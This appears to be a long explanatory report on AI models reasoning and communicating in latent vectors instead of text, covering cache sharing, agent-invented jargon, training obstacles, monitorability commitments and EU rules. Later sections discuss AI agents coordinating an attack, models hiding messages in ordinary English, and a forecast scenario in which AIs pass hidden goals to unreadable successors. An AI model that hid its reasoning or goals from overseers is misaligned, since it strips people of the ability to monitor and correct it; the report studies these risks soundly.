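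The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the fuser, unlike the text exchange, was trained for the job. The fuser is also large, with 478 million weights compared with the receiver's 596 million. To check whether training alone could explain the improvement, Fu and colleagues trained the receiver without a partner. Its average over the four tests rose from 37.0% to 41.5%, while the cache system reached 48.0%.

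But when Fu and colleagues paired the receiver with a copy of itself, it reached 46.4%. The copy had read the same question and had no extra information, yet pairing with it accounted for 9.5 of the 11 points gained. They compare this effect to looped transformers, which also process the same text further. Only about 1.5 points came from using a different model, so the experiment is better evidence that caches are fast than that models have much useful information to exchange through them.

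### Saving computation by sending more bytes

Fu and colleagues ran everything on one chip, so their times don't include sending a cache over a network, which can be slow. Suppose two copies of Llama 3 8B run on separate machines, and one has read a 2,000-token report that the other needs to know about. Text takes about 4 bytes per token, while this model's cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. The table uses the chip speeds from the earlier example, and the only network delay it counts is the time needed to move the data. Computing time includes writing and reading the message.

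| What the first agent sends | Size | Computing time | Total at 1 gigabit per second | Total at 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new 80-token summary | 320 bytes | 389 ms | 389 ms | 389 ms |
| The summary as averaged embeddings | 655 kilobytes | 389 ms | 394 ms | 389 ms |
| The KV cache for the report | 262 megabytes | none | 2,097 ms | 21 ms |
| The report itself, as text | 8 kilobytes | 32 ms | 32 ms | 32 ms |

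The cache is about 800,000 times the size of the summary. On the fast connection, which is realistic only inside a data centre, the cache still arrives long before the first agent could finish writing the summary. On the slow connection, it takes more than five times as long as the summary does. The receiver also has to keep all 262 megabytes in memory, while its own cache for the summary would take about 10 megabytes.

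The last row weakens the case against text. Forwarding the original report takes hardly any longer than sending the cache over the fast connection, because the second agent can read all the tokens in parallel. This is also true of a chain of thought that the first agent has already written. A cache saves a lot of time only when the sender would otherwise have to write something new. Larger models take longer to read a document, so a cache may save them more time.

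Text is also faster than a cache for very short messages, such as "done" or a file name. In Fu and colleagues' timing breakdown, the sender needed about 16 milliseconds per token, and matching and fusing the caches added about as much time as writing five tokens.

### When the agents are different models

Two copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, because a given number means the same thing in both. Two models with different weights can't, because even if both store information about the pencils in layer 10, they will probably represent it by different patterns of numbers. They also may not have the same number of layers.

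CIPHER can connect different models that share a vocabulary. The sender's probabilities refer to tokens that both models use, so the software can apply them to the receiver's embeddings instead of the sender's. Pham and colleagues connected LLaMA 65B and Llama 2 70B in this way. The method doesn't work for models that split text into different tokens.

Caches need a trained converter to pass between models. When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with a converted version of the sender's, average accuracy was only 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options. Accuracy rose to 44.9% when they combined the two caches and to 48.0% when they added the switches for each layer. The receiver still had to process the question's text itself, because the sender's cache could supplement that step but not replace it.

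A converter also works for only one pair of models, in one direction. A team of ten different models would need 10 × 9 = 90 converters, and an eleventh model would add 20 more. Replacing a model with a newer version would probably mean retraining all of its converters. Fu and colleagues describe keeping the amount of training proportional to the number of models as an open problem. Models that communicate in text don't need converters because they can all read text already.

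Sharing caches is therefore most practical for a company that runs many copies of one model in its own data centre. DroidSpeak extends cache sharing to different models adapted from the same original. Agents from different companies, connected over the internet, face both a slower network and a harder conversion problem. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches could improve privacy because it exposes less text, but the exchange would be as hard for a supervisor to read as for an outsider.

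### The agents that chirped

People sometimes mistake a designed channel for one the agents invented. In GibberLink, a 2025 demonstration by the programmers Anton Pidkuiko and Boris Starkov, two voice agents talk in English until they recognise each other as AI systems, then switch to a rapid series of tones. The programmers had set up the agents to use an existing protocol for sending data as sound, which produced the tones. Videos of the demonstration nevertheless prompted claims that the agents had invented a secret language.

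GibberLink's tones carried ordinary text, so anyone with the right decoder could read the conversation. Using tones may save time and computing power by avoiding speech generation and recognition, but two agents that can connect over the internet could send the text directly.

### "The ledger remembers"

Jargon that no one had designed appeared in Emergence World 2, an experiment that the New York company Emergence reported in September 2026. The company set up eight simulated towns, each with ten agents, and planned to run them for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single commercial model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents had memories, a currency, a reputation system and more than 120 tools.

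Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, describes how one agent began to use the phrase "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. Others copied it, and the agents used it nearly 5,000 times. They also gave meanings to more technical phrases:

| Phrase | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clean null" | GPT-5.5 | a verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence | 863 |
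| "name-first" | Claude Opus 4.8 | taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| "cold read" | mixed | an independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

Within days, the share of messages that the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the Gemini town and 50% in the GPT town, and passed 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town but stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the whole experiment. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

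SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), a blog post based largely on the Guardian's report, attributes the ledger phrase to a Mistral agent. If so, the best-known example came from a town where outsiders could follow nearly everything.

Some of the stranger sentences make sense once the reader knows the agents' own terms. A Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the agent meant that the paper had been reviewed three times and become more honest after each review. The researchers could not work out other phrases, such as "mouthless action-change".

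Headlines overstated the findings. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and the headline of the El País article by Fernández de Lis both suggested secrecy or exclusion. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that the experiment did not show agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding what they said. Emergence ran each town only once, so nobody knows whether the same model would become as hard to follow a second time. By late September, Emergence had not released the full transcripts other researchers would need to check the language findings.

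Unlike the Facebook negotiating agents, the Emergence agents ran on commercial models that had already been trained, so their phrases could spread only through what they read and remembered. Emergence had not told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

### Did the jargon save anything?

SmarterArticles calls the jargon compression, and some of it plainly is, since "cold read" is shorter than explaining what an independent check involves. Baronchelli also expects agents to develop shared terms when they meet repeatedly, remember earlier conversations and need to coordinate, because the terms save them from explaining everything again. But Baronchelli notes that other messages relied on metaphors or used technical words with no clear meaning, which would not save a reader any effort.

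None of the published accounts compares the agents' messages with plain English versions, or measures whether towns with more jargon worked faster. A rough calculation suggests that the known examples saved very few tokens. The agents used the three phrases in the table 3,400 times. If each use saved ten tokens, the total saving would be 34,000, while the experiment processed nearly 50 billion. Counting other phrases and the times agents reread messages would increase the saving, but a warning repeated 5,000 times could easily use more tokens than it saved.

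Larger studies offer some evidence that brevity matters. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli and co-workers, 2026) tracked invented names through more than 2.5 million messages in simulated towns, simple grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on. Shorter names were more likely to catch on in the towns and on the social network. Agents may prefer names that save effort, but short names may also be easier to copy or more like the names in the models' training text. Exposure mattered too, and agents close to a name's inventor were the most likely to adopt it.

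Copying alone can produce a shared vocabulary. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that agents had chosen on a wiki, such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08", which is too long to have been chosen to save tokens. The names contained 4,128 pieces in total but only 256 different ones. If 20% of the latest thirty names included "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. A simple model reproduced this pattern by having each newcomer usually copy pieces from recent names and occasionally invent one. The same model describes changing fashions in human first names.

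Agents can also develop conventions because they need to coordinate. Baronchelli, citing an investigation by METR and Redwood, recounts that agents in the July attack on Hugging Face shared a message board on which words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to affect what the agents did. These words, all ordinary English, helped the agents organise the attack.

To find out how much efficiency contributes, researchers need to penalize communication in some experiments and not in others. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for such controlled experiments. In one scenario, a stranger has to treat a sick alien by following instructions from a distant doctor, and the patient gets worse if the stranger and doctor take too long to communicate. Schmidt Sciences reports that agents developed their own language under pressure in another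 game, which involves spotting differences. If the same agents kept to plain English when they had plenty of time, that would be much better evidence for an efficiency effect than the results from the simulated towns.

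## What keeps AI systems using natural language?

Leading models still write out long reasoning, and most agents still send one another text, even though tokens are slow and expensive to generate. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Rauno Arike of the research group Aether collected six arguments for a move to neuralese and seven against it. Several of the arguments against it concern training, because a design that is faster to use can be much slower to train.

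### Four tokens at once

Suppose a two-layer model in pretraining reads the tokens "Cats", "chase", "small" and "mice". All four tokens are already in the document, so the first layer can process all four positions at once, and then the second layer can do the same. Each position can't use later positions, so the model can't see the next token it has to predict.

Suppose engineers feed a two-layer model's final hidden state at each position into the first layer at the next position. The first layer then can't process "chase" until the second layer has processed "Cats".

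| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Hidden states fed forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | layer 1 at all four positions | layer 1 at "Cats" |
| 2 | layer 2 at all four positions | layer 2 at "Cats" |
| 3 | finished | layer 1 at "chase" |
| 4 | finished | layer 2 at "chase" |
| 5 to 8 | finished | the same for "small", then "mice" |

The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but it takes eight stages instead of two. With 4,096 tokens and 32 layers, it takes 131,072 instead of 32. Looped transformers avoid this problem because their extra rounds happen within each position, so all the positions can still go through each round together. That may be one reason for a company to try looping before continuous thoughts.

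### Estimating the missing states

Engineers can recover much of the lost speed by running several parallel passes. The first pass feeds nothing forward, and each later pass uses the hidden states from the pass before. In the example, the result for "Cats" is exact after one pass, because nothing comes before it, and "chase" is exact after two. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives the general rule for its own latent steps, which is that the first K match the step-by-step result after K passes. Four passes through two layers would again take eight stages, so engineers save time only by stopping earlier, which works only if the remaining states are close enough to the step-by-step result.

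*The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) used six passes to add feedback to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an already pretrained model. Every layer could read and add to a second list of numbers, which carried over from each token to the next. At first the list had no effect on the layers, so the model behaved exactly as before and learned to use the list gradually. Feeding the carried-over state into the model's ordinary input instead gave only about a fifth of the improvement.

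After training on 5 billion more tokens, the converted model scored 13 points higher on the 2025 AIME competition, and 7 points higher on the 2024 one, than an ordinary model trained on the same data. Fine-tuning it took 2.9 times as much computation per token, but it still did better on competition maths when both models used similar amounts. On a broader set of tests, the two models did about equally well.

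The converted model improved more in accuracy than in speed. It wrote 9% to 16% fewer tokens on competition problems but produced them at only 66% to 86% of the ordinary model's rate, so it saved little or no time.

The converted model still writes ordinary text, but text is no longer a bottleneck because the carried numbers bypass the tokens. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples in which meaningless filler replaced part of the reasoning. With no visible reasoning, it solved 21% of a set of school maths problems when it answered immediately and 40% after a thousand filler tokens. The improvement disappeared when the researchers set the carried numbers to zero. A model can therefore keep writing natural language while doing some of its reasoning in the carried numbers.

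*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) presents a way to add feedback during pretraining without repeated passes. An already trained model first reads each text and supplies its probabilities for every next token. The new model takes these probabilities as extra input and learns to predict them. Training stays parallel because all the inputs exist in advance. After training, the model feeds back its own predictions instead.

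In a task like the five-cup shell game, a two-layer version had to track all five positions. After 12 moves, it was right every time, while the ordinary transformer that supplied its training inputs was right only 3% of the time. This version failed on sequences longer than those it was trained on. A version that learned from a recurrent model reached 96% accuracy at 32 moves, twice the longest training sequence, but this required first training the recurrent model step by step. In language models of up to 1 billion weights, the method matched or beat ordinary training that used the same amount of computation.

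### No library of latent thoughts

The internet contains an enormous amount of text in which people explain their reasoning. *13 Arguments* points out that there is no similar collection of useful continuous thoughts for a model to learn from.

This is why systems such as Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions. *MUX* (2026) does too, by training each latent step to match a stretch of the solution. Even the extra inputs that Tirosh and colleagues use are probabilities over words. These methods can compress human reasoning, but they give a model little guidance towards ways of thinking that people have never written down.

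Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. It also removes much of the speed disadvantage, because a model already has to generate its practice attempts one token at a time. According to Arike's essay, AI companies used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two had become roughly equal for that model.

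Converting a model to latent reasoning after pretraining could become worthwhile as reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training compute. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute, conversion takes 5, and latent reasoning halves the compute needed for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning originally took 1 unit, conversion would raise the total from 101 to 105.5. If it took 100 units, conversion would lower the total from 200 to 155.

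But reinforcement learning can't easily teach a model a skill from scratch, because the model has to succeed sometimes before rewards can help it. In the IBM experiment with reserved symbols, reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model to use the symbols well.

Arike's essay adds that any useful model must eventually write emails, essays and code. A model whose internal concepts are far from human language has to translate them, while one whose concepts are close to it has less to gain from avoiding words. The translation argument seems weak for long problems, since a model could reason through thousands of steps and translate only the result.

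### Long chains and long training runs

A training algorithm works backwards from an error to find how each earlier step contributed to it. Over 100 steps, the error signal grows almost 14,000-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.1, and shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.9. Either result makes learning unreliable, and researchers have known of the problem for about 30 years.

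The model also has to build on its own earlier vectors instead of correct examples. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) argues that this moves the model further from familiar inputs as the latent chain gets longer. Coconut's extra training passes are another limit, and *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) says that computing constraints have limited Coconut to six continuous thoughts. However, the method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) keeps training time nearly constant by supplying the correct intermediate states in advance.

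A common remedy is truncated training, which traces errors back through only the last few steps. Cai and colleagues traced them through the last two of their model's six passes. The model's prediction error then barely changed when it ran with anywhere from three to eight passes. When they traced errors through every pass, the model did best at the number of passes used in training.

The results also show how a shortcut can mislead developers. A version trained with two passes had the lowest prediction error of any version when tested with two passes. But in actual use, where each token depends on the exact state before it, it was no more accurate than the ordinary model.

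Depth also limits how much a model can learn in a training run of fixed length. *13 Arguments* notes that training runs rarely last more than six months, because developers want to use the latest chips and methods. In 180 days, a developer could make about 1.56 million updates to a model's weights at 10 seconds each. If a deeper design took 30 seconds per update, the developer could make only about 520,000. Larger batches of text would make up some of the difference, but beyond a certain size they help much less.

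However, a deeper model may need less data. On procedural tasks such as arithmetic with several numbers, Tirosh and colleagues' models matched or beat ordinary transformers trained on twice as many tokens. Converting a model after pretraining also avoids most of the delay, because only the last part of training uses the slower design.

### How tokens remove small errors

Suppose a hidden state represents the first result in the pencil sum as 84.2 instead of 84. If the model writes "84", the next pass starts from the exact token and the error of 0.2 is gone. If the model passes the hidden state on directly and two more steps each add 0.2, the value reaches 84.6, which is closer to 85 than to 84.

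*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* analyses this process mathematically. Each step adds a small random error and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After M steps, the expected squared error is proportional to

1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(M − 1)).

If L is 1.1, this sum is about 10 after six steps and about 900 million after 100. If L is 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3. So a long latent chain is practical only if the network reduces its own errors as it goes. Tokens don't always help either, because a model that writes "85" when its hidden state is at 84.6 makes the mistake permanent.

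*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) added random noise to the hidden states of Llama 3.2 1B while it solved school maths problems. A model that mixed latent steps with some written tokens lost less accuracy than Coconut, which used only latent steps. In a separate test on a Qwen model, the written part contained a much larger share of numbers, and fewer function words and punctuation marks, than ordinary reasoning.

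The need to remove errors is therefore a reason to use discrete symbols, but not necessarily English. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026), for example, turns continuous states into a set of discrete latent tokens, which the model can learn to predict as it would predict words. Errors build up less because the symbols are fixed, but people need a separate decoder to read them.

### Making different attempts

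Reinforcement learning compares each attempt's score with the average, as it did for the negotiating agents. If a model solves a problem in three of eight attempts and scores 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, the average is 0.375. Each success then gets a credit of 0.625 and each failure gets −0.375.

A model that writes tokens can vary its attempts at a question by sampling at random, but Coconut's latent thoughts, like CODI's, are the same on every attempt. If training compares each answer's score with the average of eight, the model learns nothing when all eight answers are the same. The model can vary the text it writes after thinking, but it still explores only one line of latent thought. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) adds that many training rules also require the probability of each step, which is easy to calculate for a token but not for a hidden state.

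Researchers can add randomness to mixtures of tokens with a method called Gumbel-Softmax, which *LEPO* (2026) uses. For each token, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln u) to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then converts the results into shares of a mixture. Suppose a model gives "9" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.45. If the draws are 0.5 for "9" and 0.9 for "6", the next input is about 84% "6". Different draws would give a different mixture. The method also provides the probabilities that training needs.

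In *Latent-GRPO* (2026), the model solved 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems without such noise. With the stronger of two noise settings, it solved 50% of them at least once in 64 attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt clearly fell.

Latent reasoning can also help in training without replacing text in the finished model. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, models did best when they trained with continuous thoughts and then reasoned in ordinary tokens.

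Cai and colleagues kept random tokens alongside their carried numbers, but reinforcement learning was still unstable when they re-estimated the numbers for each update. Accuracy on a set of development problems fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Training remained stable when they stored the original numbers and reused them. This solution is exact only if every attempt comes from the current version of the model, so it may be harder to use in large systems that generate attempts while updating the weights.

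### Who needs to read the reasoning?

Developers use the chain of thought for training as well as debugging. *13 Arguments* gives the example of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models on written reasoning. A company that moved to latent reasoning would have to replace such methods.

Kahn reports that after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was investing heavily in monitoring models' reasoning as they work. A company that can't explain an incident may have trouble preventing the next one, so readable reasoning has commercial value even to a company that cares little about long-term safety.

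Customers probably have less influence. They may want to check how a model reached a decision, especially if they are responsible for the result, but many already pay for reasoning they can't see. They could also accept an explanation written after the answer, although it might not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

AI agents also need text to work with most software tools, documents and human colleagues. An agent that thinks in vectors would still have to write search queries, code and messages. These would leave a useful record of what it did, but its reasons could stay hidden.

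Reasoning in text may also help the model itself. A commenter on Arike's essay suggests that a model could review its written reasoning, insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here", and continue from there. If the new attempt went better, developers could train the model on it. Arike agrees that this could be an advantage of text, but thinks latent models might learn to examine their own hidden states, though this could be much harder.

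Human experience is ambiguous about whether thinking needs language. Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and some people report having no inner speech, but most people find it useful to write things down. The essay treats all of this as weak evidence about machines.

### What developers have agreed to do

In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked leading developers to take three steps:

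1. Develop standard tests of how well people or software can monitor a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the documents that companies release with new models.
3. Consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The third request covers architecture. Developers might consider whether to adopt a new design that lacks monitorable reasoning, and explain their decision in the system card if they release the model. They might also return to an earlier version if monitorability declined during training. The paper does not ask companies to rule out latent reasoning, and it warns that a firm promise to preserve today's chain of thought could hinder better safety methods. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, but they signed as individuals, so it does not commit their employers.

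OpenAI has done much of what the first two requests call for. It introduced a set of tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and later released most of the test data, as Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

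OpenAI also published GPT-6 Astra's poor monitorability results in the system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, and released the model anyway. This is compatible with the third request, which asks developers to weigh monitorability against other considerations but sets no minimum. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised in September to share more about Astra's architecture.

### What the EU code requires

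Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice, companies report what the researchers asked for to the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. This is broadly true for companies that follow the code, but they have some room for judgement.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to give the AI Office a report on each model it covers. The report must include information that helps the office understand whether the model materially changes the most serious risks. Examples include a new architecture that substantially improves efficiency or capability, and a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read. A new design with both features would very probably belong in the report, but the chapter does not list every architectural change that companies must mention.

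Companies normally have to submit the report by the time they put the model on the market. They must also keep a detailed description of the model's architecture and provide it if the AI Office asks, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The public may see much less, because companies have to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

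The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. Martino Lena also warns that companies still partly define what counts as safe. The code does not prohibit latent reasoning, but a company that used it would have to show that the remaining risks were acceptable.

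### If latent reasoning worked much better

The technical obstacles help explain why latent reasoning does not yet have a large advantage. If it gained one, that would mean developers had already solved some of these problems or found that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Cai and colleagues added only 2,752 weights to a model with 4.2 billion, which also suggests that trying a new design may not require pretraining a new model.

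Models might still need reliable symbols and varied attempts, but developers could meet that need with codes that people can't read. Models would also still need text to interact with people and existing software. Neither need would require them to put their intermediate reasoning into words.

Companies would still have reasons to keep reasoning readable, especially after the incidents of 2026. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. But a company that accepted a much weaker model to keep its reasoning readable would risk losing customers to competitors that did not. Arike doubts that companies would accept this disadvantage for long, and a commenter predicts that all of them would switch away from readable reasoning once they had dealt with the immediate problems in the models' behaviour.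 Companies would find restraint easier if their competitors agreed to the same limits or governments enforced them.

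## Would AI systems that design their successors choose less readable ones?

AI companies are handing more of their research to AI systems, and those systems might one day choose between a readable design and a more efficient one. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet".

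### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Anthropic proposed ways to track this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "led" means Claude can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how each kind of task was done, and had a separate Claude grader rate the level of automation, so the model rated its own contribution.

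OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures working time instead. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. People still decided which ideas to pursue and which systems to scale up, so at OpenAI, at least, they would also have decided whether to loop a model's layers or give it continuous thoughts.

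METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar view of Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the website Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

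### What automated searches have looked for

AI systems have already searched for new architectures on a small scale. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system that proposed designs, tested them, analysed the results and used them to propose more. It worked on linear attention, a form of attention that takes less computation and keeps a running summary of the text instead of separate results for every token. After 1,773 experiments, it had found 105 designs that performed better than earlier ones. The best design's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times as large as that of Mamba2, another existing design.

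Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, divided the work of designing language models among several agents. Some agents proposed designs and others criticised them. The system then wrote the code and trained the models. It tried many designs at 14 million weights and fewer at each larger size, up to 350 million. It produced 1,162 designs, and the best beat models such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common tests.

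Both projects selected designs for performance, and neither lists readability among its main aims or results. Measuring it might have taught the researchers little. Linear attention normally passes its summary to the same layer at the next token, so it doesn't remove the text bottleneck. The models in the second project were so small that they would have needed training on worked solutions before they produced much of a chain of thought to read.

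According to *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), language models often propose designs from a narrow set of patterns in their training data. This could keep an automated researcher close to ordinary transformers, although its training data may now also include many papers on latent reasoning.

In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs the first version of a neural network and divides it into named slots, and a conventional search program tries different parts in each slot. The language model's proposals improved quickly and then levelled off, and the conventional search improved the design further. The gains came mainly from the architecture, not from the training settings the model chose. Engineers could also use such slots to protect readability by leaving the step that turns hidden states into tokens outside them, so that the search could not remove it.

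None of these systems had to choose between readable and unreadable reasoning for a leading model, so any claim about what they would choose is a forecast. The rest of the case relies on argument and invented examples.

### Why more testing could favour unreadable designs

An automated laboratory can test far more designs than human researchers. Suppose unreadable designs score half a standard deviation higher than readable ones on average, and the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width. If the laboratory tests one of each, the unreadable design scores higher about 64% of the time. If it tests a thousand of each, the highest-scoring design is unreadable about 85% of the time.

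Testing more designs makes the winner more likely to be unreadable only if unreadable designs already have an advantage. If the two kinds were equally good on average, the winner would be readable half the time, however many designs the laboratory tested. Latent methods currently have no clear advantage on long problems. In this example, the performance lost by requiring readability also doesn't grow with more testing, because the best of a thousand readable designs is still, on average, only half a standard deviation behind the best unreadable one.

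Automation may also reduce the need for people to understand each step. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and that attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding sessions. If agents also debugged new models, fewer people would notice that a model's reasoning had become harder to follow, and fewer would lose time because of it.

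### Two candidates and four rules

Suppose an automated researcher has to choose between two designs. Design A reasons in text. It solves 80 out of 100 problems for a total of $10, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90 out of 100 planted cases of cheating. Design B uses continuous thoughts. It solves 82 problems for $6, but the monitor catches only 40 cases. A design earns one point for each problem solved and loses one for each dollar spent.

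| Rule | Design A | Design B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved minus cost | 80 − 10 = 70 | 82 − 6 = 76 | B |
| Add 0.1 points per case caught | 70 + 9 = 79 | 76 + 4 = 80 | B |
| Add 0.2 points per case caught | 70 + 18 = 88 | 76 + 8 = 84 | A |
| Require at least 80 cases caught | 70 | rejected | A |

Under the first rule, the researcher chooses B because it is better and cheaper, not because it is unreadable. If the two designs had the same score, the rule would not favour A, and successive choices could drift towards unreadable designs by chance.

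Giving readability a weight allows gains elsewhere to outweigh it. Design A catches 50 more cases but scores 6 points lower than B, so it wins if each case is worth more than 6/50 = 0.12 points. But a later version of B might solve 95 problems for $5. With the higher weight, it would score 90 + 8 = 98 and beat A again. The minimum requirement would still exclude this version, but that would mean giving up 20 points on the original scale, and a company under pressure from competitors might well lower the requirement.

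A design can also meet a minimum by luck, and the more designs a laboratory tests, the more likely it is that some will. If the monitor would catch 70% of cases on a design in the long run, it has about a 1.6% chance of catching at least 80 in a test of 100. If a laboratory tested 1,000 such designs, about 16 would meet an 80% minimum. Retesting the selected design on new cases would usually reveal whether it had passed by luck.

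Engineers can instead set a limit on the architecture. Redwood Research designed its measure of hidden serial computation to accompany a proposal that companies disclose how far their architectures allow latent reasoning and communication. The measure depends only on the design, so luck in testing would not affect it, but a limit on it would still allow text that has drifted from ordinary language.

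### Why an AI researcher might want readable models

Automated researchers have to find mistakes, too. If a new model gets a proof wrong, its written reasoning may show the step where it failed, and the researcher can then use a text search to look for the same mistake in thousands of other attempts. If the model reasons in continuous thoughts, the researcher might first have to work out what they represent. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites the writer nostalgebraist's view that a legible chain of thought makes a model more capable from the user's point of view. The same could be true when the user is another AI.

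Text also makes it easier to compare models and hand over work. Suppose one agent has run 200 experiments and a newer model takes over. The newer model can read a written log, but it can't directly use the old model's hidden states because its weights are different. Every generation of successors would face the same problem.

People also still need to follow the work. In OpenAI's figures for the last six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. As long as that is true, an agent that explains itself clearly will be worth more to the company than an equally able one that doesn't.

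These needs apply more to records of the research than to everything the new model thinks. An automated researcher could keep notes in English about a successor that reasons in vectors, and use tools to translate the successor's hidden states only when it needed to. In the earlier invented example, written reasoning used 400 units of computation per answer and continuous thoughts used 50. If translating an answer's thoughts took another 400 units and the researcher inspected one answer in 20, the average would be 50 + 400/20 = 70 units. Writing out all the reasoning would use less computation only if the researcher inspected more than 87.5% of the answers.

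That saving depends on accurate translations, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's methods worked much less well on wrong answers, which are the ones a researcher would have to diagnose. Automated researchers might improve these methods quickly, since they could run many tests on each thought. But methods that let an AI researcher fix a model may not give people the information they need to supervise it.

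### The *AI 2027* forecast

The best-known forecast of such a change appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has thousands of copies of a model, Agent-2, doing AI research in March 2027. With their help, the company develops "neuralese recurrence and memory" and builds it into the next model, Agent-3.

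The recurrence works much like Coconut's continuous thoughts. Agent-3's long-term memory is also a store of vectors instead of written notes. Some memories last for a single task, while others are available to all the agents working for one person or company. People have to ask the model to summarise its thoughts or try to decode them with limited tools.

The authors guessed that leading companies had not adopted the idea by 2025 because the gain was small compared with the loss of parallel training. They expected the tradeoff to be much better by April 2027 because techniques would improve and a larger share of training would take place after pretraining. The reason they give for adopting it is therefore efficiency. In their account, Agent-3 is not plotting against the company when it first appears, and nothing suggests that Agent-2 wanted a successor people couldn't read.

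A second breakthrough in the scenario could also make reasoning less visible. OpenBrain lets Agent-3 think about a problem for a long time, then trains it to reach the same conclusion in fewer steps, and repeats the process. A model trained this way would need to write out less of its reasoning, even without neuralese. Better text prediction can have a similar effect by improving what a model can do without a chain of thought.

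The authors treated neuralese as one possibility. They suggested that models might instead think in efficient artificial languages, or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English. They also thought the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, which would make bad goals much easier to notice and the story more optimistic.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team had tried to get the main points right but considered many of the details unlikely. He also described how, in the worse of the scenario's two endings, later AIs use their control of research to pass their own goals on to their successors. An AI that wanted to hide its goals would have another reason to choose an unreadable successor, whether or not that reduced costs.

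AI Futures Project's timing estimates have moved both earlier and later. In early 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* had placed the neuralese breakthrough in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication. At the slower pace, the breakthrough would come after about 35 months, in early 2028. The grading covered only predictions for 2025, which did not include neuralese.

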